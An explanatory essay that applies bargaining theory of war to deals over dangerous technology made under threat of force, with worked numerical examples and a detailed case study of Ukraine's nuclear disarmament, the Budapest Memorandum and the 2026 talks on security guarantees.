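# Deals for dangerous technology made under threat of force: how they are struck and whether they last

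## How the possibility of seizure shapes a deal

In December 2003, Libya agreed in negotiations with Washington and London to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Nobody had attacked Libya over the programme, but Muammar Qaddafi's government knew that American and British forces had invaded Iraq nine months earlier over similar accusations and overthrown its government. Eight years after the deal, as the political scientist Reid Pauly recounts in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), American and British airpower helped to topple Qaddafi.

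Governments and companies have struck or proposed many deals in which one party agrees on paper to hand over, share or limit a dangerous technology, while the other could take it, destroy it or punish a refusal. These deals have covered warheads, reactors, enriched uranium, chip factories and, lately, advanced AI. Political scientists analyse them mostly with tools they built to explain war, because wars raise similar questions. If both parties can see that force would bring them losses, why don't they always settle first, and what keeps a settlement in place afterwards?

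The holder is the party that has the technology and faces a demand to hand it over, share it or limit it. The stronger party is the one that could seize or destroy the technology, or punish the holder for refusing. A deal under threat is an agreement that the holder formally consents to when the stronger party could respond to a refusal with force or compulsion. Each party's fallback is what it would get without a deal. Threats and defences matter mainly because they change these fallbacks.

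The economist Thomas Schelling used the word compellence for a threat meant to make someone act, and deterrence for one meant to keep someone from acting. Compellence is usually harder. The threatener has often begun to inflict pain by the time it makes its demand, so it has to promise to stop. An assurance is this promise not to punish or attack a holder of the technology that complies. The holder may have a technical defence, such as a lock, remote shutdown, encryption or self-destruction, that reduces what a seizure would yield. It may also have a counter-threat, which is a way to harm the threatener in return that is separate from any technical defence.

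### What counts as consent

Libya's government agreed, and its agreement matters in law, but how much depends on the kind of pressure it was under. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void, meaning it has no legal force, if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

The article has a narrow scope. It doesn't void treaties obtained through force that the Charter permits, such as force authorised by the Security Council. It also largely excludes economic pressure. At the conference that adopted the convention, a group of mostly developing states wanted to add economic and political pressure to the text, but Western states resisted, and the delegates settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. Finally, the article covers only treaties, and governments often write technology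 deals as political statements that they do not intend to be legally binding.

A state that wants a deal declared void because it was made under threat of force needs evidence of the threat. In the early 1970s Iceland's foreign minister complained to the International Court of Justice that his country had concluded a 1961 fisheries agreement with Britain while the Royal Navy was using force to oppose Iceland's fishing limits. In 1973 the court accepted that an agreement concluded under threat of force is void, but it declined to act on what it called a "vague general charge" without evidence.

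Companies' deals are governed by contract law, which has its own test for coercion, called duress. In the usual American formulation, a contract is voidable if an improper threat induced a party to agree and left it no reasonable alternative. A voidable contract, unlike a void one, stands unless the victim moves to set it aside. English courts apply a similar test of illegitimate pressure. A threat to do something lawful, such as to stop buying, seldom qualifies as duress, so a government can probably threaten to use a statutory power it actually has without making the contract voidable.

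Calling a deal made under threat "voluntary" therefore means only that the holder formally consented and preferred the terms to what it expected if it refused. Both can be true of a treaty that Article 52 makes void and of a contract that any court would uphold.

### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of why a threatened party and the party threatening it can usually find terms. In its example, two players must divide $100. Either can fight instead of bargaining, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting. The cost of fighting creates this range of acceptable settlements, and Fearon asks why parties ever fail to reach one.

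Seizing a technology, unlike seizing cash, may destroy part of its value. The share that remains usable after a seizure is the surviving value. In an example with invented numbers, the technology is worth 100 to whoever has it, an attempt to seize it succeeds with probability 0.8, and the surviving value is one half. The attempt itself leaves the stronger party 10 worse off and the holder 15 worse off.

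By attempting seizure, the stronger party can expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 100, or 40, less its costs of 10. Its fallback is therefore 30, and it will accept no deal worth less. The holder keeps the technology only if the attempt fails, so it can expect 0.2 × 100, or 20, less its own costs of 15. Its fallback is 5, so it would concede up to 95 to avoid the attempt. Any transfer of value between 30 and 95 leaves both sides better off than seizure would. The range is 65 wide because force would waste that much, with 25 in direct costs and 40 in expected damage to the technology.

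This calculation doesn't determine where in the range the terms will fall. If the stronger party can make a final offer, they will be near 95, and if the holder can, near 30. These figures are net transfers, so a holder could give up the entire technology, worth 100, and receive between 5 and 70 in compensation. Even a large payment is therefore weak evidence that the holder was free to refuse. Without the threat, the holder's fallback would return to 100, and it would give up any part of the technology only at full price.

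Some technologies look impossible to split, since a state either has a working bomb or it doesn't. Fearon thought such indivisibility could in principle block a settlement but rarely does, because the parties can pay each other, link the issue to others or take turns. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) goes further and attributes the failure to a commitment problem rather than to indivisibility. In a commitment problem, a deal both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Suppose the parties draw lots for the object, with the same odds of winning that force would give them. Both should prefer the draw, since it gives them the same chance without the damage of a fight, but the loser can still turn to force afterward.

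### What a technical defence changes

If the holder has a good self-destruct mechanism, so that only a tenth of the value survives, the stronger party's expected gain from seizure drops to 0.8 × 0.1 × 100, or 8. After costs of 10, it would lose 2, so it does better not to try. An attempt would still be very bad for the holder, whose fallback in that case remains 5, but the holder has no reason to expect an attempt and so no reason to concede anything to avoid one.

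With these numbers, even an imperfect lock defeats the threat, as long as surviving value is below 12.5 percent. But the result is fragile. If a cheaper method, such as theft by copying, cuts the stronger party's costs from 10 to 2, seizure yields a net gain of 6 even against the good lock.

A lock is worth less against a stronger party that mainly fears the technology than against one that wants to use it. Suppose the stronger party gains 20 if the holder no longer has a working version, whatever the stronger party keeps for itself. Seizure is then worth 0.8 × (10 + 20) − 10, or 14, and self-destruction gives the attacker most of what it wants. Such a gain is plausible because guarding against a dangerous technology costs money every year. Powell bases a separate mechanism on that cost, and cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet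 Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

The stronger party can also leave the technology alone and punish its holder. Suppose the lock is still good and the stronger party gains nothing from denying the holder the technology, but it can impose a separate punishment, such as sanctions or strikes on other targets, that lowers the holder's payoff by 40 and its own by 5. A holder that refuses a deal keeps its technology, but the punishment reduces its payoff from 100 to 60. It therefore has reason to concede up to 40 if it believes the stronger party will carry out the punishment.

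| Situation | Stronger party's payoff from carrying out the threat | What the holder has left if it does | Most the holder would concede |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seizure, half the value survives | 30 | 5 | 95 |
| Seizure, a tenth survives | −2 | 5 | 0, because the threat isn't credible |
| A tenth survives, separate punishment | −5 | 60 | 40, if it believes the threat |

The lock protected the object, but no encryption scheme can stop the stronger party from blocking the holder's exports, cutting off its loans or attacking its airfields. To fend off that punishment, the holder needs a counter-threat, allies, or good grounds for thinking that the stronger party is bluffing.

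### The promise not to punish

In the last row of the table, the stronger party loses 5 by punishing a holder and gains nothing in return, whether the holder refused or complied. On these numbers alone, it would never punish anyone. A holder that takes the threat seriously must think the stronger party has other reasons to punish that outweigh the loss, such as maintaining its reputation, satisfying voters who want the holder hurt, or weakening a rival. Some of those reasons remain even after the holder complies.

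Schelling observed that compellence needs an assurance as well as a threat. "Stop or I'll shoot" implies "and if you stop, I won't". The victim has to believe both parts, since someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give anything up. Pauly complains that scholars have accepted this point and then ignored it. In many models the assurance is automatic, on the grounds that nobody would take on the burden of punishing a party that has already given in.

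His own theory, which he also set out in an earlier article, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), is that the steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the promise to spare a complying target less credible. He calls this the assurance dilemma. In the simplest case, a stronger threatener is easier to believe when it threatens to strike, but there is also less to restrain it once the target has complied. Pauly argues that this is one reason powerful states' threats fail as often as they do.

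Pauly makes the argument in words, but simple arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. Let q be the chance of punishment after a refusal and r the chance of punishment after compliance. If punishment would do the holder 40 units of harm, it will concede at most 40 × (q − r), which is 32 when q is 0.9 and r is 0.1. Now suppose that the stronger party masses troops, recruits angry allies and has its legislature write sanctions into law. Refusal will certainly bring punishment, so q rises to 1. But the allies and legislators may not back down when asked, so r rises to 0.5. The holder will now concede only 20, even though the threat to punish refusal has become more believable.

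A more severe threat can partly make up for weak assurance. If refusal brings certain punishment, a threat worth 40 can win a concession of 30 only if r, the chance of punishment despite compliance, is no higher than 0.25. A threat worth 120 can win the same concession with r as high as 0.75. This fits Pauly's claim that targets accept bigger risks to avoid worse punishments. It also fits his claim that some assurance is always necessary, since even the most severe threat wins no concession when punishment is as likely after compliance as after refusal (r = q).

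A stronger party may punish a holder that did as it asked, for several reasons. It may never have meant to bargain. Japan kept its diplomats talking in Washington in 1941 after it had decided on war. It may want to make an example of the holder. In 1975, when Cambodian forces had seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger called for air strikes as a warning to others, even after the crew's release was secure. It may have several disputes with the holder and threaten the same punishment over all of them, so conceding on one does not prevent it. Or a holder that opens its laboratories may reveal how far its work had progressed, and the stronger party may decide that it asked for too little.

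Each of these suggests a different remedy, and Pauly offers one for most of them. A threatener can tie each demand to its own punishment, so that a partial concession earns partial relief. It can also show the holder how much it already knows, so that the holder loses less by confessing. The hard case is an insincere threatener, who is set on attacking anyway. Pauly argues that such a threatener is less likely to spend the effort and political capital these remedies require. That seems right, but it improves the holder's odds without guaranteeing that the threatener is sincere.

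Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes the same balance from the sender's side. A state that threatens and reassures at once has to signal that it is hostile enough to act on the threat, but not so hostile that it will attack even if the target complies. He argues that reassurance is systematically harder. A truly resolved state can often show its resolve with little sacrifice, but gestures of goodwill tend to leave even a well-meaning state more vulnerable. Well-meaning states therefore hold back from making them, which makes it harder to tell them apart from hostile ones.

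Pauly treats assurance as a type of commitment problem that differs from others mainly in timing. A holder can fear that the stronger party will carry out its threat right after the holder complies, or that it will make further demands in five years. The holder won't agree to a deal if it expects the threat to be carried out immediately, but it may still sign if it worries only about later demands.

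### Why a deal holds or breaks

Reaching a deal and keeping it are separate problems, which Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models as two linked phases. States first bargain over the terms, then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once but both lose if cheating becomes the rule. Because no court or police force can enforce the deal, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because it gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

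Take the stronger party's side of the calculation. Let C be its yearly gain while both keep the deal, D its gain in the year in which it breaks the deal, and P its yearly gain after the deal has collapsed. Let δ (delta) be the weight it places on next year's gains compared with this year's, somewhere between 0 and 1. Keeping the deal for good is worth C/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth D now and P in every later year, or D + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping pays at least as well if

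δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

With D at 70, C at 40 and P at 30, the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. A stronger party will keep its word if it values next year's gains at least three quarters as much as this year's.

But the terms themselves can raise the threshold. When the holder hands over equipment, stocks or know-how, the stronger party needs the holder less and faces weaker retaliation. It then loses less if the deal collapses, so it has less reason to keep its side. If the handover raises P from 30 to 38, the threshold rises to 30/32, or about 0.94. If P reaches 40, the stronger party loses nothing from a collapse, and no degree of patience short of perfect will save the deal.

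The threshold can also fall. A counter-threat that would make the aftermath of a seizure miserable, reducing P to 10, lowers the threshold to 0.5. Splitting the handover into instalments has the same effect if it cuts what the stronger party could seize in any one year from 70 to 50 and leaves P at 30.

The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that the deal ends for some outside reason, such as a change of government. A leadership that values next year at 0.95 of this year, but sees a one-in-five chance each year that its successors will tear up the agreement, has an effective δ of 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. That is just above the original threshold and well below 0.94. The holder can also cheat, by hiding part of what it promised to give up, so the deal lasts only if each side's δ meets its own threshold.

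In Fearon's two-phase model, a long future makes a deal easier to keep but can make it slower to reach, because it is worth holding out for better terms if they will bind for a long time. Scholars of cooperation had mostly concluded that a long future is good for deals.

The formula also assumes that the victim of a breach survives to respond. In his 1995 article, Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day for years doesn't make it safer for them to trust each other, because a gunslinger who is shot in the back cannot retaliate. A holder whose government might not survive a broken deal is in much the same position, so promises of future cooperation are worth very little to it.

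### When the technology is itself the source of power

Most commitment problems that end in violence involve a shift in power, and dangerous technologies can shift power greatly. Fearon's analysis of preventive war applies directly when a holder's programme is advancing. The holder's declining rival strikes early because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the holder is stronger, and it may do so even if it never expects the holder to attack. The holder would like to promise moderation, but both sides know that it will drive a harder bargain as soon as it can.

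Fearon notes that the rising side can give away or limit the source of its new strength, which is what a deal to limit a technology does. This solves the holder's commitment problem, since the stronger party couldn't trust what the holder would do with the technology. But it creates a commitment problem for the stronger party, because the holder can't trust how it will be treated once it no longer has the technology.

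Powell argues that bargaining breaks down when the change in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount that the parties save by not fighting. This condition covers preventive war, surprise attack and disputes over strategic ground. In the simplest version, fighting destroys a fraction d of the value whoever wins, and one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If the parties care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now whenever Δ × (1 − d) is greater than d. If fighting destroys a fifth of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough. If it destroys half, no rise is large enough, because Δ would have to exceed 1. Low surviving value therefore both discourages seizure and lets a bargain withstand larger shifts in power.

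The size of each concession also matters. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models bargaining over things such as territory, where a concession today changes each side's odds of winning a later fight. In his model, the weaker side doesn't fight at once, even though each concession invites another, as long as small concessions change the odds only slightly. Each time, the demanding state asks for just enough to leave the other indifferent between yielding and fighting, and the other yields. The concessions stop at a stable division if possession has a weak effect on the odds, but if the effect is strong, the side that began with less ends up with almost nothing, without a war.

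That result fails when one step changes the odds abruptly, as gaining control of a mountain pass might. In Fearon's model, a sudden jump of any size can cause war if the parties are patient enough. Powell points out that this depends on a technical feature of the model, in which the losses from fighting become negligible compared with the benefits of a long enough future. If fighting instead destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause war. If d is a fifth, that threshold is again 25 percentage points.

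Neither of them was writing about technology, but the distinction applies there too. Gradual handover makes a deal safer only when the item can be handed over in parts. A country can ship out its enriched uranium a tonne at a time, and each side can watch how the other behaves between shipments, but a decryption key or a set of design files changes hands all at once.

Yoder adds that good behaviour during the handover may not prove much, because a state that is gaining power has good reason to cooperate while others can still constrain it. Such a state will also be more willing to fight as it grows stronger. A handover that strengthens the stronger party should therefore make its threats easier to believe and its assurances harder to believe, so the deal itself recreates the assurance dilemma.

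### What the numbers leave out

The two sides generally don't know these numbers, although everything so far has assumed they do. Suppose the parties in the first example disagree only about the chance that a seizure would succeed. The stronger party still puts it at eight in ten, so it demands at least 30. The holder, confident in its guards, puts it at one in ten. It expects an attempt to leave it with 90 − 15, or 75, so it will concede no more than 25. No deal is acceptable to both, although one of them must be badly wrong. Fearon argues that ignorance alone isn't enough to cause a fight in such cases, because the parties could share what they know. But each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can take the other's word.

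Technical defences make this worse. Suppose the holder has the good lock, which leaves a surviving value of 0.1, but the stronger party thinks it equally likely to be the poor one, which leaves 0.5. The stronger party then expects 0.3 on average, which makes seizure worth 24 − 10 = 14, so it goes ahead. A lock deters an attacker only if the attacker believes it works, and the most convincing demonstration may also show the attacker how to get round it.

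The model also treats each side as a single actor. Powell shows that a government may reject a settlement that would be good for its country if fighting and winning would improve its own chances of staying in office. The incentive to refuse grows with the odds of victory and the value of holding power at home. Pauly focuses more on divided authority. A president who promises to lift sanctions may need the consent of a legislature that would rather keep them, and the holder knows this. Pauly's dilemma is most concrete here, because the president cannot later undo the law that made the threat credible.

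Third parties may be the largest omission. A threatener often gathers a coalition to make its threat effective, and some members, whom Pauly calls spoilers, will want more from the holder than the leader does. In 1757 the French general Montcalm promised safe passage to a British garrison surrendering at Fort William Henry. His Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay, had not agreed to this, and they attacked the retreating column. The French appear to have meant their promise but couldn't make their allies keep it.

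## Ukraine's nuclear weapons, 1991 to the present

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Over the next four and a half years its government sent every warhead to Russia. In return it got reactor fuel, debt relief, money for dismantling missiles, and written promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia broke those promises in 2014, when it seized Crimea, and again in 2022, when it invaded on a much larger scale.

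Force played a larger part in the collapse of Ukraine's nuclear deal than in its making, and Ukraine had less to give up than the size of the nuclear arsenal suggests. Even so, Ukraine has become the standard example of a country that gave up a dangerous technology and came to regret it.

### What Ukraine held and what it controlled

The strategic weapons, those that could reach the United States, carried about 1,900 warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined. In *The Trilateral Process* (2011), Steven Pifer, who took part in the later talks as an American diplomat, counts 46 SS-24 missiles with ten warheads each, 130 SS-19s with six each, and 44 bombers that carried nuclear cruise missiles. Ukraine also had about 2,500 tactical weapons, shorter-range arms for the battlefield, though some estimates are as high as 4,000.

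Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, couldn't fire any of the strategic missiles, because only the Russian president had the briefcase and the code that activated the launch system. Kravchuk wanted to be able to stop a launch from Ukrainian soil and asked specialists for a blocking device, but it proved infeasible. Instead, he shared a spoken code with the general who commanded the missile forces in Ukraine, who was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it. The historian Mariana Budjeryn calls this a procedural veto, because it depended entirely on the general's loyalty. She describes the arrangement in her reply to Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025), in *The Disintegration of the USSR*, a forum on her book.

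Ukraine did have the warheads. Until the autumn of 1993, American officials assumed that Russian guards stood inside the storage sites. Their Ukrainian counterparts then told them that the only Russian servicemen in the country belonged to the Black Sea Fleet. Budjeryn had written that Moscow kept control of three central storage sites, but she now accepts that Ukrainian forces also took those over in 1992. Russian officers seemed surprisingly calm about this. They had served beside the Ukrainians in the Soviet rocket forces and trusted them, though they had also removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

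Many nuclear weapons have a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use. These locks normally protect a weapon's possessor against thieves, but Ukraine didn't have the codes, so the locks protected Russia against Ukraine. Ukraine therefore had less to gain from keeping the weapons if negotiations failed. The locks didn't help Russia get the weapons back, though, because Ukraine could still refuse to let them leave, and this made the warheads worth something in a negotiation even though Ukraine couldn't use them.

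Nobody outside the Russian military could be sure that every weapon had such a lock. Budjeryn wrote that all Soviet tactical weapons had one, but the general who ran Russia's warhead directorate later said that his forces were not fully equipped with the locks until 1993. Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian nuclear historian, argues that even Russian officials may not have known whether the tactical weapons in Ukraine had locks, which would explain why they hurried to remove the weapons.

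Even if Ukraine had got round the locks, it would have needed much more to maintain an independent nuclear force. Shortly after independence, senior missile officers spent a day going through the requirements with Ukrainian officials. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire before 2000. Ukraine would have to find a supply of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts a nuclear explosion and decays over time. It had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, so it couldn't be confident that ageing warheads would work. It could mine uranium but not enrich it, and it had no plant for extracting plutonium. It had two radars from the Soviet early-warning network, but the satellites and command centre were Russian. Pifer puts the cost of filling these gaps in the billions of dollars, if not tens of billions, at a time when Ukraine's economy was collapsing.

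It is uncertain how long Ukraine would have needed to gain independent control of the weapons. Western analysts have cited a figure of 12 to 18 months since the 1990s, but this is at best a rough guess about when Ukraine could have launched the missiles. Keeping the warheads in working order would have been a much longer project. American officials believed that Ukraine might have the technical ability to take over launch authority, but they tended to discount Russian claims that it was trying to do so.

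The Ukrainian government never published the results of its review. Pifer suspects it feared that doing so would weaken its bargaining position by showing the other side how poor Ukraine's options were without a deal.

### How much of the pressure was force

Russian officials threatened force at least once. In early 1992 Kravchuk halted the removal of the tactical weapons, saying he had no proof that Russia was dismantling them. According to an American intelligence report that Sinovets cites, Russian officials warned that the remaining weapons "may be destroyed at their current locations". Transfers resumed within about a month. Russia agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantling, but Budjeryn found that Ukraine's defence ministry, then under heavy Russian influence, had restarted the shipments without the consent of civilian leaders.

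Kravchuk seems not to have known how fast the weapons were leaving. In Washington on 6 May he told reporters about half had left. The next day he said all had left except those of the Black Sea Fleet. The withdrawal came close to a seizure under cover of an agreement, and afterwards his government insisted on a say in what happened to the strategic weapons.

Nothing like this happened with the strategic warheads. Russian politicians did make claims on Ukrainian territory, and in July 1993 Russia's parliament voted unanimously that Sevastopol, the fleet's main port in Crimea, was a Russian city. President Boris Yeltsin's government distanced itself from the vote. If anything, such claims made disarmament harder, because they gave Ukrainian nationalists a reason to keep the weapons.

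Some officials in Kyiv believed that nobody would let Ukraine keep the weapons and stay independent. But Pifer writes that few people expected a major military clash with Russia, and that Budjeryn found no widespread fear of one. The loudest advocate of keeping the weapons seemed more concerned with deterring the United States than Russia.

The most important threat was isolation, and it came largely from Washington. American officials made clear, mostly by implication, that Ukraine could not expect normal relations with the West if it kept nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave that position legal weight, since it recognises only five nuclear-armed states and makes no provision for a sixth, even temporarily. Budjeryn, in *Inheriting the Bomb*, treats the treaty as an important cause of Ukraine's decision to give up the weapons, alongside economic trouble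 and diplomatic pressure from Washington and Moscow.

Russia also had leverage because Ukraine owed it between $1.5 billion and $2 billion for natural gas, and it occasionally reduced the flow. But more than 80 percent of the gas that Russia sold to western and central Europe crossed Ukraine in pipelines, so Ukraine could threaten those deliveries in return, and Russia had to be careful. Ukraine's bargaining position also weakened as the warheads aged, because each year of delay left it with less to sell.

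Ukraine made this deal under threat, mainly of isolation and economic pain. Force would probably have mattered more if Ukraine had begun serious work on launching the missiles itself. Pifer thinks any effort to keep them might have caused a crisis with Russia.

### From Massandra to the last trains

In May 1992 Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol. The protocol made it a party to START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on cutting strategic weapons, and committed it to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. Kravchuk promised in a letter to eliminate all nuclear weapons on Ukrainian territory within seven years. After that the argument was mostly about what Ukraine would get in return and when it would give up the weapons. Ukraine had some leverage over both because Russia's parliament would not let START I take effect until Ukraine joined the NPT, and the American government wanted the matter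 settled before a 1995 conference on extending the NPT.

Russia and Ukraine first tried to settle the terms by themselves. In September 1993 Yeltsin and Kravchuk met at Massandra, in Crimea, and announced that all the warheads would go to Russia within two years of Ukraine's ratifying START I. Russia would return the warheads' uranium as reactor fuel. Kravchuk also agreed to sell Ukraine's share of the Black Sea Fleet in exchange for Russia cancelling $2.5 billion in energy debt.

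The agreements collapsed almost at once. Critics in Kyiv accused Kravchuk of giving up too much for too little, and Russian officials accused the Ukrainians of tampering with the text. One of Kravchuk's advisers had reportedly deleted the word "all" from the commitment to transfer all the weapons. The two sides still disagree about whether he did it before or after they had finished and initialled the document.

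American officials had been content to leave the talks to Russia and Ukraine, but now they joined. Russia accepted them because they wanted the same outcome it did, and Ukraine accepted them because they might get it better terms. In November Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, ratified START I on condition that Ukraine receive security guarantees, financial aid and payment for the tactical weapons already removed, and it offered to eliminate only 42 percent of the strategic warheads. The American and Russian governments rejected the ratification as invalid. Pifer later asked a former senior Ukrainian official whether the president and the Rada had been playing good cop and bad cop, and the official dodged the question.

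By January 1994 two points were left to settle. Ukraine was willing to send the last warhead by 1 June 1996, but Kravchuk didn't want the Rada to see such an early date. Russia was willing to pay for the tactical weapons, but not publicly, in case other former Soviet republics asked for the same. The Americans suggested putting both commitments into private letters between the three presidents. Bill Clinton then stopped in Kyiv on his way to Moscow, found Kravchuk wavering, and warned him that backing out would risk major damage to relations with the United States. The next evening Clinton had to talk Yeltsin out of reopening the terms. All three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement on 14 January.

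The table sets out the terms as Pifer gives them, including those that the governments settled a few weeks later.

| Who paid | What it gave | For what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic warheads; elimination of its missiles, silos and bombers | The payments and promises below |
| Russia | Reactor fuel equivalent to the uranium in the strategic warheads, less processing costs | The strategic warheads |
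| Russia | Cancellation of $400–520 million of Ukrainian debt | The tactical weapons removed in 1992 |
| United States | At least $175 million | Dismantling missiles, silos and bombers |
| United States | $60 million to Russia, as an advance on uranium purchases | Starting the fuel shipments |
| United States, Russia and Britain | Security assurances | Ukraine's joining the NPT |

The debt relief covered between a fifth and a third of Ukraine's gas debt, and Russia was unlikely to collect that money anyway. American aid was worth more than the table shows. By March 1994 the Clinton administration planned to give Ukraine $700 million, including support for economic reform.

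Ukraine sent warheads to Russia and received fuel in return, in monthly instalments. Within the first ten months, Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads and Russia was to send fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Either could stop if the other did. Ukrainian experts monitored the dismantling of the warheads in Russia. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief threatened to delay the final shipments, but the two governments resolved it, and the last two trains left on 31 May.

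Instalments made the exchange self-enforcing while it lasted, but they couldn't enforce the security promises. These had a clear commitment problem, because they would matter most after the last trainload of warheads had left, when Ukraine had nothing more to withhold.

### What the Budapest Memorandum commits its signatories to

Ukraine received those promises in Budapest on 5 December 1994, when it joined the NPT. The Rada's resolution to join had caused a last-minute problem by declaring that Ukraine owned nuclear weapons. Leonid Kuchma, who had succeeded Kravchuk as president, resolved this by handing over the resolution with a diplomatic note confirming that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state.

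The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) has six short clauses. In the first, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirm their commitment to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders. In the second, they reaffirm their obligation not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter. The third clause rules out economic coercion. The fifth rules out using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joins a nuclear-armed state in attacking one of the three countries or their allies.

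Only two clauses deal with what happens if something goes wrong. Under clause 4, the three states will seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". Those last words appear to apply to both aggression and threats, so an invasion with conventional weapons doesn't trigger the clause. Even after a nuclear attack, the three states would only have to ask for help from a council in which Russia has a veto.

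Under clause 6, all four states will consult if a question arises about the commitments. Ukraine's negotiators thought this very important, and it was the closest they got to a procedure for disputes. But the clause sets no deadline and no penalty for refusing to attend. The text does not commit any state to defend Ukraine.

American officials chose the word "assurances" deliberately. To them, a guarantee implied a commitment like the one the United States had made to its NATO allies, which might be legally binding and might involve fighting. An assurance was a weaker political promise. James Baker, secretary of state when Ukraine first raised the issue, agreed to offer assurances only if they repeated commitments the United States had made elsewhere. State Department lawyers watched the wording so that no president would have to ask the Senate to ratify a treaty. When Ukraine's deputy foreign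 minister proposed a treaty in July 1993, American officials objected strongly.

Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both "assurance" and "guarantee", and the memorandum's title in those languages is usually translated with "guarantees". American negotiators had anticipated this problem. While preparing the Trilateral Statement, they read into the record that the word should have the sense of the English "assurance", and the other two delegations agreed. The memorandum contains no such note, and its three language versions are equally valid. Ukraine's government treated it as a treaty in effect and registered it with the United Nations in October 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea.

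The difference between the two words affects what the United States and Britain owed Ukraine. It does not excuse Russia, which broke its promise not to attack. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has claimed that his country's only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. That obligation is in clause 5, but clauses 1 and 2 also applied to Russia.

A more binding document might not have helped much either. Pifer and colleagues point out that Russia's actions in 2014 and 2022 also violated the UN Charter and a 1997 treaty of friendship with Ukraine. Ukraine lacked a partner with a duty to respond, or some other way to impose serious consequences for a breach, and giving the document a stronger title would not have provided either.

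### From the invasions to the talks of 2026

Ukraine tried to use the memorandum's consultation clause. In March 2014 the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, declined to join them. Days before the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene the signatories, without success. Russia vetoed Security Council resolutions on its actions in both 2014 and 2022. The American and British governments imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but the memorandum did not require either.

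By late 2026 the same question was central to talks on ending the war. American, Ukrainian and Russian negotiators discussed security guarantees in Abu Dhabi on 10 November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine pushes to end war before reshaping European security* (2026). At a meeting in Berlin nine days later, the American envoy Jared Kushner said President Donald Trump was ready to consider an arrangement modelled on Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

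The offer is vaguer than it sounds. People familiar with the talks told the Kyiv Independent that American negotiators had privately ruled out sending troops or setting up bases (*US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees*, 2026). Even under NATO's own Article 5, each ally decides for itself what help to give. Zelensky has told allies that he doesn't understand what an American commitment would mean without troops or bases, and he wants the response to an attack put in writing.

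He also wants guarantees that will outlast Trump's presidency, the Romanian agency Mediafax reports in *SUA și Ucraina, în dezacord privind garanțiile de securitate de după război*. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has said that any guarantees must also be acceptable to Russia, and Russian officials have called foreign troops in Ukraine a legitimate target. The terms that would make a guarantee believable to Ukraine are therefore the ones Russia is most likely to reject.

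Kyrylo Budanov, Zelensky's chief of staff, seems to have taken a lesson from the Budapest Memorandum. He told reporters that the document's name matters less than how it sets out the response to a new attack, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Cum va fi protejată Ucraina după încheierea războiului?*. On 30 November, after meeting NATO's commander in Europe, Zelensky wrote that the guarantees were taking on "a much more concrete form", according to Enikos's *Ζελένσκι* (2026). The negotiators still had to finalise the terms.

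### Would keeping the weapons have deterred Russia?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent. He wrote that Ukraine could not match Russia's conventional forces and that no Western state would give it a meaningful security guarantee, so only nuclear weapons could reliably protect it against a Russian attempt at reconquest. Some officials in the first Bush administration had also seen a nuclear Ukraine as a useful hedge against a resurgent Russia, but none of them challenged Baker, who wanted a single nuclear power in the region.

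Mearsheimer was right about the guarantee and right to worry about Russia, but his case is weak on how Ukraine would have turned the arsenal it had into one it could use. Ukraine would have had to take over the launch system while Russia, which had thousands of working warheads, was watching. Russia would have had a strong reason to act before the work was finished, and its officials had already talked of destroying tactical weapons where they stood. The American government, which might have restrained Russia, also wanted the weapons gone.

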